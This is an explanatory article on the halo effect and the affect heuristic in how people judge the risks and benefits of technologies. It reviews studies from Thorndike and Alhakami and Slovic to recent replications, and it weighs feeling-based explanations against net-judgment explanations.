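# The halo effect and the affect heuristic in judging the risks and benefits of technology

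## How did the halo effect come to explain judgments of risk and benefit?

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence judgments of separate qualities. A manager who likes an employee, for instance, may rate the employee's punctuality and technical skill generously. Psychologists first noticed the effect in ratings of people and later found a similar pattern in ratings of technologies. People who like nuclear power tend to call it both safe and useful, while people who dislike it tend to call it dangerous and unnecessary.

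Many researchers explain this pattern in judgments of technologies by affect, a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall feeling about a thing when they judge its risk, benefit or other qualities. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) chose the word "heuristic" because consulting a ready-made feeling takes less effort than weighing pros and cons.

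The evidence consists mostly of ratings. Researchers ask people how risky and how beneficial something is, usually on a scale of 1 to 7 or 1 to 10, and call the answers perceived risk and perceived benefit. Higher perceived risk goes with lower perceived benefit, a finding called the inverse relationship. This relationship could hold even if feelings had nothing to do with it. People who rate this way are not necessarily making a mistake, since some technologies may really be both dangerous and useless.

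### From people to technologies

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying how military raters had scored their men. He used correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from +1 (perfectly together) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, which the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reproduces, intelligence correlated +.58 with leadership, +.51 with physique and +.64 with character. These correlations look too high for such different qualities.

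Correlations like these don't show whether the overall impression caused the specific ratings. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested this by showing 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students also rated his mannerisms and accent lower when he was cold. Those who watched without sound rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically whichever version they saw, so the difference came from what he said and how he said it.

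Research on technology began with a different question, which was how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to infer the answer from historical data, assuming that trial and error had already balanced the two. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that assumption, and in 1978 they asked people instead. The participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, nuclear power, vaccinations and swimming. Some judged only the risks and others only the benefits. The instructions told those judging benefits to ignore the risks and assess "the gross benefits, not the net benefits", and told those judging risks to ignore the benefits in the same way.

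Later writers, including Finucane and colleagues, often cite the 1978 study as an early observation of the inverse relationship, and Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, describes its result as a negative correlation. But the original investigators, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, still saw "little systematic relationship" between perceived risks and benefits across hazards in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s. The level of risk that people were willing to tolerate did rise with benefit in these studies, but that is different from how much risk they think exists.

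Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study closely with 75 Americans online and again found no significant link, with perceived risk accounting for half of one per cent of the variation in perceived benefit. Participants gave the least risky or least beneficial item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, with no upper limit. On average, smoking (risk 56, benefit 13) and vaccinations (risk 20, benefit 70) fit the inverse pattern very well. But fire fighting (56 and 59), police work (54 and 61) and nuclear power (64 and 58) scored high on both, and food colouring scored 17 on both. These items offset the ones that fit the pattern, leaving no significant link overall.

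The inverse relationship is puzzling because it is plain for some technologies but absent from the list as a whole. The study's design makes this harder to explain. No participant rated both risk and benefit, so nobody could check whether the people who thought nuclear power dangerous were also the ones who thought it useless. In a newer replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) had every participant rate both qualities for 24 activities so that they could analyse individuals' ratings.

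### Three kinds of correlation

When the same people rate both risk and benefit, researchers can correlate the ratings in three ways, and the results can differ widely. A correlation across items uses the average risk and average benefit rating of each technology. A correlation across people uses each person's risk and benefit ratings of a single technology, or each person's average ratings over several technologies. A correlation within a person uses one person's risk and benefit ratings of several technologies. The table below gives invented ratings from four people on a scale of 1 to 7, with risk first and benefit second.

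| | Cigarettes | Nuclear power | Vaccines | Correlation within the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 3 | 7, 1 | 3, 7 | −.94 |
| Ben | 7, 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | −1 |
| Chloe | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 1, 7 | −1 |
| Dev | 5, 1 | 1, 7 | 1, 5 | −.94 |
| Average | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | |
| Correlation across people | 0 | −1 | 0 | |

All four people rate cigarettes as riskier and less beneficial than vaccines, so the averages in the second-to-last row give a correlation of −1 across items. But among the ratings of cigarettes alone, risk and benefit are unrelated. Ana and Ben both rate the risk at 7, and they rate the benefit at 3 and 1. Chloe and Dev both rate the risk at 5, and their benefit ratings are also 3 and 1.

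Nuclear power is the opposite case. It divides the four people completely, and those who see more danger in it see less use. Its averages are still 4 and 4, the same as if everyone were indifferent. If every technology on a list divided people this way, all the averages would be near the middle of the scale, and the correlation across technologies could be close to zero even if people who rated the risk higher consistently rated the benefit lower. The 1978 null result is therefore compatible with a strong inverse relationship across people.

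Real data show the same spread. In one experiment by Finucane and colleagues, among students who rated without time pressure, the correlation between risk and benefit was −.62 across 21 items. The average correlation was −.33 within each person across those items, and only −.12 across people for each item.

Another weakness of correlations across items is that their precision depends on the number of technologies and hardly at all on the number of people. Toby Wise pointed this out in his review of the plan for Frank's replication, which Chambers oversaw as editor (Chambers, 2022, *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*). Wise calculated that with 14 items, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about .68 or stronger.

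### The study by Alhakami and Slovic

Alhakami and Slovic brought these measures together in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship* (*Risk Analysis*, 1994). They began by reanalysing a Canadian survey in which 1,261 people had rated 33 items. Across items, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −.23. This is weak and, with only 33 items, could easily have arisen by chance, so on this measure the Canadian data hardly differ from those of 1978.

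The negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings was faint in the averages but much clearer in the other two measures, which paired each individual's own ratings. Across people, the correlation was negative for 32 of the 33 items, and within a person, it was negative for 83% of respondents.

The inverse relationship is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions among both people and topics. Slovic and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Tiemann and Tiemann sorted respondents by how they viewed a set of hazards. The "polarized" group saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and less beneficial ones as high in risk. The "trade-off" group saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial, and others as low on both. In *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, Harding and Eiser (1984) had 159 people judge 15 health-related items and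 found that the direction of the relation depended on the issue.

Alhakami and Slovic had 100 students in Oregon rate the risks and benefits of 40 items. Across students, perceived risk and benefit were negatively correlated for 38 of the items. The correlation was −.52 for water fluoridation and −.40 for nuclear power, both subjects of long public disputes, but +.06 for surgery. Someone can find surgery frightening without thinking it less beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants later gave surgery a fairly high risk score and the second-highest benefit score of 30 items.

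Nearly all of the 40 correlations were negative, which is more impressive than the size of any one of them. They were negative even though some people use the upper end of every scale, a habit that pushes correlations across people in the positive direction. However, the same 100 students produced all 40 results, so the results are not independent confirmations.

Alhakami and Slovic also measured the distance between each person's risk and benefit ratings for an item. Smoking had the largest average distance, 5.24, because nearly everyone rated it very risky and almost without benefit. Its correlation across people was only −.22, because a correlation depends on people differing and they mostly agreed about smoking. Distance is large whenever the two ratings are far apart, even if everyone gives the same pair of numbers. In the invented table, all three technologies have an average distance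 of 4, although the correlation across people is −1 for nuclear power and 0 for the other two.

The distance between a technology's risk and benefit ratings allowed a test of the idea that overall evaluation explains the pattern. If a general liking or disliking shapes both ratings, people should rate a technology they strongly like as low in risk and high in benefit, and one they strongly dislike as high in risk and low in benefit. Their two ratings of a technology they feel neutral about should be fairly close together. Plotted against evaluation, from bad to good, distance should therefore form a U.

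The students' good-bad ratings bore this out. A curve, which can be high at both ends, explained .72 of the variance in distance, compared with .19 for a straight line. This was the study's main reason for linking the inverse relationship to a person's overall evaluation of a technology. The finding resembles a halo effect because a general judgment of good or bad goes along with judgments of two qualities that are separate in principle.

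The result is weaker than the jump from .19 to .72 suggests. The evaluation score was a factor, meaning a composite of rating scales that tend to move together, and it included both "good-bad" and "dangerous-safe". Rating how dangerous something is comes very close to rating its risk. This overlap alone would make the score partly predict the gap between risk and benefit, so it accounts for some of the .72.

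The same curve also did not appear when Alhakami and Slovic used correlations instead of distance. If strong feeling ties the two judgments together, one might expect the most negative correlations for the technologies that people feel most strongly about. Smoking suggests a partial explanation, since people who agree in disliking something give similar judgments, and this lack of variation can weaken a correlation. Still, the support for the role of evaluation comes only from the distance measure, which shares content with the evaluation score.

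The overall evaluation may also have come after the ratings of risk and benefit. A student who has concluded that a technology is safe and useful has good reason to call it good, so the evaluation may summarize the two ratings rather than produce them. Nisbett and Wilson had warned of another problem with correlational studies of the halo effect. A football player and a drama student may have different standards for both likability and good looks, so the people each finds likable may also be those each finds handsome, even though neither judgment influenced the other. Ratings of nuclear power could be correlated for a similar reason. One person may value low-carbon electricity and judge risk by past deaths, while another values local control and judges risk by the worst possible accident. The first person would probably rate the benefit higher and the risk lower than the second, which would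 produce an inverse relationship without a halo effect.

Alhakami and Slovic acknowledged that their study could not show which explanation was right. They found the shared-feeling account attractive, in which one overall feeling shapes ratings of both risk and benefit. Its main rival is the net-judgment account, in which people subtract the benefit when asked about risk and subtract the risk when asked about benefit. For example, someone who thinks that a vaccine has real side effects but saves many lives may give it a low risk rating, meaning "not very risky, all things considered".

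Even a small amount of subtraction can produce a substantial negative correlation. If people's private opinions of a technology's risk and benefit are unrelated and vary equally, and everyone subtracts a fraction *k* of the other quantity from each answer, the correlation across people is −2*k*/(1 + *k*²). This is −1 when *k* is 1 and −.38 when *k* is only one fifth, which is about the correlation among the Oregon students for nuclear power. The 1978 instructions to judge gross risks and gross benefits were meant to prevent this subtraction, but participants may not manage to avoid it even when they try. Since both accounts predict negative correlations, telling them apart requires an experiment that changes people's feelings or their opportunity to deliberate, as Finucane and colleagues later attempted.

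## Does an overall feeling cause both judgments?

The shared-feeling and net-judgment accounts both predict a negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings. A short calculation shows that we can't tell which account is right from the size of the correlation either.

### Two routes to the same correlation

Take one technology and many people. Let *r* be a person's private belief about its risk, *b* the belief about its benefit and *f* the overall feeling. Suppose that the three are unrelated across people and that each has a variance of 1. On the net-judgment account, people subtract a fraction *k* of the other belief from each answer:

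risk rating = *r* − *kb*

benefit rating = *b* − *kr*

The covariance of these ratings is −2*k*, and each has a variance of 1 + *k*². Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation, −2*k*/(1 + *k*²). On the shared-feeling account nobody subtracts anything, but a good feeling lowers the risk rating and raises the benefit rating, each time with weight *a*:

risk rating = *r* − *af*

benefit rating = *b* + *af*

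The covariance is now −*a*² and each variance is 1 + *a*², so the correlation is −*a*²/(1 + *a*²). With *a* = 0.79, the correlation is −.38, the same as when people subtract one fifth of the other belief (*k* = 0.2). The Oregon students' ratings of nuclear power therefore fit either account.

The accounts differ in how much influence they require. To produce a correlation of −.38, feeling has to account for 38% of the variance in each rating, while the subtracted belief has to account for only 4%. Subtraction requires less because each belief enters both ratings, with opposite signs. A moderate correlation is therefore poor evidence of strong feelings. Both processes could also operate in the same person.

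Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, concluded that people rate net risk, with some of the benefit already subtracted. They reanalysed ratings that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had collected from 175 people in the late 1970s, using the averages for 84 products, technologies and activities. They used regression, which estimates how well each of several measures predicts an outcome when the others stay constant. Items that brought more economic benefit or more pleasure had lower perceived risk, after allowing for expected deaths, threats to future generations and two other characteristics. The standardized coefficients were modest, at −.14 for economic benefit and −.19 for pleasure, compared with +.37 for expected deaths.

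Their results for dread fit that conclusion less well. The questionnaire described dread as something people have "on the level of a gut reaction", which makes it closer to a feeling than perceived risk is. The two benefit measures predicted dread about twice as strongly as they predicted perceived risk (−.28 and −.38), and expected deaths hardly predicted it. This is easier to understand if people feel better about useful or fun things than if they are doing subtraction. But a regression on averages can't show what any individual was doing, so it supports neither account very firmly.

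### Ratings made in a hurry

The accounts lead to different predictions when an experimenter interferes with how people answer. Finucane and colleagues first tested time pressure. They reasoned that if feeling is a shortcut, people in a hurry should rely on it more, which should strengthen the inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings. If the relationship came from deliberate subtraction, time pressure should weaken it.

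Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia were randomly assigned to rate 23 items with or without a deadline. Each student rated every item for risk and then every item for benefit, or the reverse. In the time-pressure group, a clock on the screen turned from green to red over 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until the student clicked on the scale. The other group could take as long as they wanted.

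The mean correlation within a person was −.45 under time pressure and −.33 without it. This difference had a one-tailed *p*-value of .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about one time in twenty. The more usual two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, gives a *p*-value of about .11. Finucane and colleagues wrote only that the difference "approached significance".

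The correlation across people changed more, from an average of −.12 without time pressure to −.37 with it. It was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, and for alcoholic drinks it went from +.07 to −.71. However, the difference was statistically significant for only five items, and the correlations for mobile phones and microwave ovens changed in the opposite direction. The 19 results are also not independent, because the same students rated every item and a few unusual people in a group of 28 can shift many correlations at once.

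The deadline also made little difference to how long people took. Students with the clock spent an average of 101 seconds rating the risks of 23 items, or about 4.4 seconds per item, while students without it spent 127 seconds, or about 5.5 per item. One extra second per item seems unlikely to make people weigh pros and cons instead of consulting a feeling, although the clock and the beeping may have flustered the students as well as hurried them.

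Even a large and reliable difference would count against only the version of the net-judgment account in which subtraction takes effort. Someone who understands "risky" to mean "bad on balance" doesn't need to subtract anything and can answer in four seconds.

No direct replication of the time-pressure experiment seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence, from a study of choices, is not encouraging. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, people chose between medical lotteries, which arouse strong feelings, and separately between financially equivalent money lotteries, which arouse weaker ones. They used different strategies for the two kinds of lottery, but time pressure did not widen that difference, and it slightly narrowed the differences in risk aversion and decision quality.

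If people rely on feeling when they have little mental capacity to spare, those with less mental ability should also rely on it more. Nolte and Löckenhoff (2020), in *Affect Heuristic*, tested this with 195 adults aged 21 to 90 and mostly found no connection between ability and reliance on feeling. The people who relied on feeling most in one task also differed from those who did so in the other two. But in the risk and benefit task, they measured reliance on feeling by the distance between the two ratings of only three food additives. The ratings of smoking showed that this distance can be large without any correlation between risk and benefit, so the null result is not strong evidence either.

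### Information about one quality only

The second experiment by Finucane and colleagues had about four times as many participants. Students in Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a scale of 1 to 10, read a short passage about each, and then rated them again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low. (The paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another. The four groups add up to 219.)

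The low-risk passage about nuclear power described a good safety record, close federal regulation and plants built to resist accidents, but it did not discuss benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as the researchers intended. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, a change nearly as large.

Individual answers were much less orderly. Each student read three passages, giving 657 trials, and the passage moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in 50% of them. In those trials, the rating of the unmentioned quality moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all trials. Still, predicted movements in the unmentioned quality were about twice as common as opposite ones when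 the passage had moved its target, compared with a nearly even split of 20% to 15% when the target rating hadn't changed.

Finucane and colleagues contrasted their prediction with how an analytic reader would respond. Such a reader would see that information about risk has no direct bearing on benefit and would leave the benefit rating unchanged. The results count against the idea that everyone reads this way, but a person who makes net judgments, subtracting risk from benefit, would also change her rating. If she learns that nuclear power is safer than she thought, she has less risk to subtract, so her benefit rating goes up. The experiment therefore shows that information about one quality changes ratings of the other, but not that a feeling connects them. Finucane and colleagues acknowledged that neither of their studies ruled out cognitive strategies.

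Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with the original passages and far more people. They registered their plans in advance and analysed answers from 1,552 participants, half American and half British. The table shows the average change in the rating of whichever quality, risk or benefit, the passage did not discuss.

| Passage | Unmentioned quality | Predicted change | Observed change |
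|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went as predicted and were large compared with their standard errors of 0.05 or 0.06. But the prediction in the third column follows from both accounts. After reading about a technology's dangers, people should rate its benefit lower whether they like the technology less or subtract its risk from its benefit.

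Neither account easily explains the sizes of the changes. In Efendić and colleagues' regression, risk ratings differed by about 2.8 points between the high-risk and low-risk passages, and benefit ratings differed by 1.75 points, or roughly 62% as much. Between the high-benefit and low-benefit passages, benefit ratings differed by about 2.3 points, but risk ratings differed by only 0.48, or roughly 21% as much. On the net-judgment account, these percentages are the fractions that people subtract, so the fraction would have to be about three times as large when they judge benefit as when they judge risk. That is possible, but the simple formula assumes a single habit of answering for both judgments. The shared-feeling account also needs an extra assumption, that information about risk affects people's feelings more than information about benefit does. Efendić and colleagues suggest this but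 did not measure it.

Neither account easily explains the low-benefit result. People took in the information, since the passages lowered their benefit ratings, but they did not rate the risk higher. In the original experiment, the only two exceptions among twelve averages also came from low-benefit passages, those on nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendić and colleagues offer two explanations. News that something is not very useful may be too bland to change how people feel about it, or people may know that things with little benefit are rarely allowed to be very dangerous. The nuclear passage could also have suggested lower risk directly, because it described nuclear power as a small and replaceable source of electricity, and having fewer reactors reduces the chance of an accident.

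A flaw in the design may be responsible instead. Neither experiment included a group that rated the technologies twice with only a neutral text in between, so neither shows how much risk ratings would have changed without a passage about benefits. If people's second risk ratings tend to be about 0.4 points lower than their first, whatever they read, then the low-benefit passage raised perceived risk by about a quarter of a point relative to that baseline, as predicted, and the high-benefit passage lowered it by the same amount.

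Neither experiment measured people's feelings about the technologies after they had read the passages. Efendić and colleagues found that the change in the target rating statistically accounted for part of the change in the other rating. This could happen if people inferred one quality from the other, or if a feeling changed both ratings. Efendić and colleagues point out that the words alone may also produce this result, if people hear "risky" as another word for bad and "beneficial" as another for good.

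### Changing the feeling itself

A better test would change people's feelings without telling them anything about the technology. If one feeling shapes both ratings, an unrelated bad mood should raise perceived risk and lower perceived benefit. If people only subtract one belief from another, the mood should not change either rating.

Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008) came close to this in *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*. A few months after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which left more than six hundred Swedes dead or missing, they had some students in Sweden write down the first images that the word "tsunami" brought to mind, while a control group did not think about the disaster. In the second of two studies, 125 people then judged how likely 15 events were to happen in their own lives, including a heart attack before 50, gum problems and a doubled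 income.

Before making these judgments, the students who had thought about the tsunami also listed other major natural disasters. Those who had to list two, an easy task, were much more pessimistic than the control group. Those who had to list six, a hard task, were no more pessimistic than the control group, although they reported the same low well-being as the students who had listed two. Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that struggling to think of six disasters made people doubt that their bad feeling was a good guide to risk.

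This is some of the best evidence that feelings can affect judgments of risk, because a tsunami in Asia does not change a Swedish student's risk of gum problems. It also fits the idea of a heuristic, since people seem to have used the feeling as evidence and set it aside when it looked unreliable. But although the students' pessimism score combined good and bad events, they did not rate the benefits of anything, so the study did not test judgments of both risk and benefit.

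In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) used pictures to evoke fear. People who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region perceived a greater risk of flooding than a control group did. The effect of the feeling is harder to separate from the effect of information here, because a photograph of a flooded house also reminds people what floods can do. Flooding also has no obvious benefit to rate, unlike nuclear power.

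Västfjäll (2014), in *The affect heuristic, mortality salience, and risk*, collected ratings of both risk and benefit in a survey of 733 Swedes in the months after the tsunami. The feelings people reported were associated with higher perceived risk and a stronger link between risk and benefit. But this was not an experiment, and seeing more danger may have made people feel worse. Much research assumes that feeling drives perceived risk and not the reverse, according to *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a paper on climate change. Efendić and colleagues' replication asked only the American half of its participants about their current mood, and the link between risk and benefit was slightly stronger among those in a more pleasant mood. Too few of the Americans were in a bad mood to show much about the effect of negative feelings.

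Memory is another possible influence on perceived risk. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, asked 143 Americans to estimate how many people die each year from 11 causes, such as stomach cancer and car accidents. For each cause, they first tried to recall either two or eight people they knew, or knew of through others, who had died from it. Half the time they also saw an upsetting picture. Asking for eight deaths instead of two raised the median estimate from 25,000 to 30,000, but the pictures had no significant effect.

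This only appears to contradict the tsunami study, where trying to recall more examples made people less worried. Efendić varied how many deaths people looked for, not how easy the search felt. Efendić's examples also concerned the risk people were judging, whereas the Swedish students listed disasters and then judged their own careers and health.

Efendić's experiment did not compare memory and feeling on equal terms. The pictures lowered people's ratings of their feelings only from 18.47 to 17.40 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Stomach cancer is unpleasant to think about with or without a photograph, so the experiment hardly tested what a substantial change in feeling would do. The memory task also had a problem, since in more than 60% of the trials people couldn't recall a single death.

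The role of feeling also depends on what people are asked to judge. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How do people judge risks*, found that the cases people could recall from their own social circle best explained their judgments overall. Feeling mattered relatively more when people judged how risky something was than how often it happened. Studies of the inverse relationship ask how risky something is, so results based on death-toll estimates, like Efendić's, probably understate the role of feeling in those studies.

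## When is it a mistake to see a risky technology as less useful?

Ratings of risk and benefit may be accurate even if one feeling shapes both. Someone who calls cigarettes dangerous and useless because they dislike them is roughly right. To call the inverse relationship between the ratings a mistake, we need to know how risk and benefit are actually related, or find ratings that change for a bad reason.

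### The real relation between risk and benefit

Finucane and colleagues argued that risks and benefits are different in kind. For example, the benefit of roller blades is an enjoyable pastime, and the risk is an injury from a collision with a car. They also argued that risk and benefit tend to be positively correlated across activities, because very beneficial activities may be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban dangerous activities that bring little benefit. If they are right, people who rate riskier activities as less beneficial have the overall relation backwards.

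But Finucane and colleagues did not measure the real relation between risk and benefit, and they labelled their graph "hypothesized". Later papers state the claim with varying confidence, also without measurements. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) says that risks and benefits are correlated "positively (if at all)". *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues) omits "if at all". *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* (Watson, Zizzo and Fleming, 2016) describes the two as independent.

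Two qualities can be different in kind and still be correlated, as height and weight are. The argument about bans also depends on which activities we compare. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of activity: risky and useful, risky and useless, safe and useful, and safe and useless. Across all four, the correlation between risk and benefit is 0. If the law bans the risky and useless activities, the correlation among the other three kinds is +.5. But if a researcher's list includes the banned activities and leaves out the safe and useless ones, the correlation is −.5.

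The argument also doesn't address the correlation across people for a single technology. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power can't all be right about its risk, but the pattern across other activities doesn't show who is wrong.

### Ratings of 64 activities

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, analysed ratings of 64 activities by 575 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third both, on a scale of 1 to 7. Across the activities, risk and benefit ratings correlated at −.85 when the same people gave both and −.86 when separate groups gave one each.

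People who rate both risk and benefit may want their answers to be consistent. After calling skydiving dangerous, they may hesitate to call it beneficial. But the people who rated only risk or only benefit had no other answer to match, so a wish to be consistent can't explain the whole correlation. One feeling about an activity could still explain it by influencing both kinds of rating. People could also be subtracting benefit from risk, because someone who rates only risk can still take the benefit into account.

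Real differences between the activities could also produce the correlation. In a second study, 41 students at Linköping University rated almost the same list, and their ratings of cocaine and reading seem reasonable. Taking cocaine averaged 6.22 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, while reading averaged 1.42 for risk and 6.10 for benefit.

The students' averages also show how much the correlation depends on the choice of items. Across ten everyday technologies on the list (cars, commercial flights, ferries, trains, bicycles, X-rays, vaccinations, painkillers, television and video games), the correlation between average risk and average benefit is +.07. Adding guns and tanning salons changes it to −.70. We can't generalize from ten hand-picked items to all technology, but a couple of items that people rate as both risky and useless can create a strong inverse relationship. This may partly explain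 why the 1978 list, which included fire fighting and police work, gave such a different result.

In the first study, the mean correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit within a person was −.50. This is weaker than the correlation across items, partly because averaging many people's ratings removes individual differences. Skagerlund and colleagues treat each person's correlation as an index of how much that person relies on the affect heuristic. But the index doesn't measure error, because somebody who judged all 64 activities perfectly might also have a negative correlation.

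### Do careful thinkers show a weaker link?

If the inverse relationship comes from a quick intuition, people who check their intuitions should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues examined this in their second study with a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer. In one of its three problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10.

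Students who solved more of these problems had a weaker inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings. The correlation between test score and the index was .44, or .32 after allowing for general intelligence. With 41 students, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about .01 to .57, so the true correlation could be substantial or almost zero. Skagerlund and colleagues also tested several other abilities, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they advised caution because of the small sample. Even a reliable correlation would not settle what causes the inverse relationship, because students who are good at trick questions may simply be better at rating risk alone when asked to.

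A much larger survey found the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccination and two uses of gene technology. They also measured need for cognition, meaning how much people say they enjoy thinking, and expected a weaker inverse relationship among those who scored high. But among the 635 highest scorers, the correlations across people between perceived harm and benefit to humans ran from −.39 for pesticides to −.60 for vaccination. Among the 500 lowest scorers, all five were positive, from +.34 to +.44.

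Sleboda and Lagerkvist suggest that people who like thinking may use their reasoning to defend views they already hold. But careless answers may explain the positive correlations among the low scorers. Of the 30 statements about thinking, 12 express a liking for it, and 18 express a dislike and are scored in reverse. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to every statement therefore scores 84, low enough to fall in the bottom group. If the same people also carelessly gave similar numbers for harm and benefit, their ratings would be positively correlated. The group's average ratings of harm and benefit fit this explanation, since they all lie between 6.4 and 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 11.

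The people who enjoy thinking also seem to have judged vaccination more accurately. On average, they rated its benefit to humans 8.69 and its harm 4.35, while the other group rated them 7.37 and 6.79. Vaccines do far more good than harm, so a wide gap between the two ratings is a sign of knowledge here.

### Ratings that change for a bad reason

A clearer sign of error is a rating that changes in response to something irrelevant. For example, the Swedish students became gloomier about their own futures after thinking about the tsunami. A 2007 review by Slovic and colleagues describes another example, this time among experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. When these clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to a Mr Jones would commit violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When others read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused.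 The risk is the same, but follow-up studies found that the first wording brought frightening images to mind. Neither example involves a judgment of benefit, however.

The experiments with one-sided passages involve both risk and benefit, but it is less clear that the information about one was irrelevant to the other. Finucane and colleagues asked how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole", which sounds like a request for an overall verdict. Their low-risk passage on nuclear power also mentioned that federal regulators work at every plant. A reader might conclude that the government values nuclear power, since it supervises the plants instead of closing them.

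But regulators' tolerance of a technology should push the benefit rating the other way. Suppose that dangerous technologies remain legal only if they are useful. We should then think a legal technology more useful if we learn that it is dangerous than if we learn that it is safe. In the example of the four kinds of activity, every risky activity that is still legal after the ban is useful, compared with only half of the safe ones. The participants changed their ratings in the opposite direction, so this inference doesn't explain the results.

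Some inferences from risk to benefit might be reasonable. A nuclear plant that has few accidents should have fewer shutdowns and produce more electricity. The high-risk passage described waste that needs protection for thousands of years, at a cost that reduces what society gains. Someone who changes a benefit rating for reasons like these is not making a mistake. A stricter test would have people rate a benefit that safety can't affect.

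Watson and colleagues' survey of British consumers about the unlawful downloading of music and e-books comes closer to this. In it, "risk" meant only the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Getting a song for free doesn't make the downloader harder to catch. The correlation across people between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −.15 for music and −.20 for e-books, so each rating accounted for only about 2% to 4% of the variance in the other. Perhaps people are less likely to answer such specific questions from a general feeling, or by subtraction. Even this weak correlation need not reflect an error, because people who download a lot may learn that it is convenient and that nobody punishes them.

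### Do experts do the same?

Experts have more facts, but this does not always remove the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. According to Slovic and colleagues, it appeared in ratings by members of the British Toxicological Society, and its strength was related to their feelings about the items. In a second study, the toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 tended to judge this exposure riskier for chemicals they had rated worse, though one might expect uniformly low risk ratings at such doses. The median correlation was −.50.

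This looks like a mistake, but a correlation doesn't show how large the differences were. It could be −.50 even if every toxicologist rated every exposure as almost harmless. A toxicologist's feeling that benzene is bad also presumably comes from knowing what benzene does, so the feeling contains information about risk. In an earlier study that Slovic and colleagues cite, toxicologists distinguished between levels of exposure to a cancer-causing agent, while the public was more likely to think any exposure quite risky. Sleboda and Lagerkvist note that other comparisons of experts with the public have given mixed results.

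Finance provides a better standard for judging experts, because there is good reason to expect risk and return to rise together. Investors usually want a higher expected return before they will accept more risk. In *Judging Risk and Return of Financial Assets* (2000), Yoav Ganzach tested whether analysts' judgments fit this pattern. Slovic and colleagues report that analysts who thought an unfamiliar stock was good expected it to have both a high return and a low risk, while their judgments of risk and return for familiar stocks were positively correlated. The judgments of unfamiliar stocks are stronger evidence of error than the ratings of cocaine or vaccines, because they conflict with a well-established expectation about the market. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar stocks also suggests that people rely on an overall impression mainly when they know little else.

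### When feelings are a good guide

Relying on an overall impression is often sensible. Slovic and colleagues point out that people had to judge whether water was safe to drink long before anyone invented probability theory. They also argue that nobody can act rationally without feelings.

Their main evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes. These patients could still reason and remember, but they had trouble connecting feelings with the consequences of their actions. In one experiment, people drew cards from four decks to win or lose money. Healthy people learned to avoid the decks that offered large prizes but occasionally brought catastrophic losses. The patients did not learn this and lost a great deal. They reacted normally to losses, but showed no alarm, as measured by sweating, before they chose from a dangerous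 deck.

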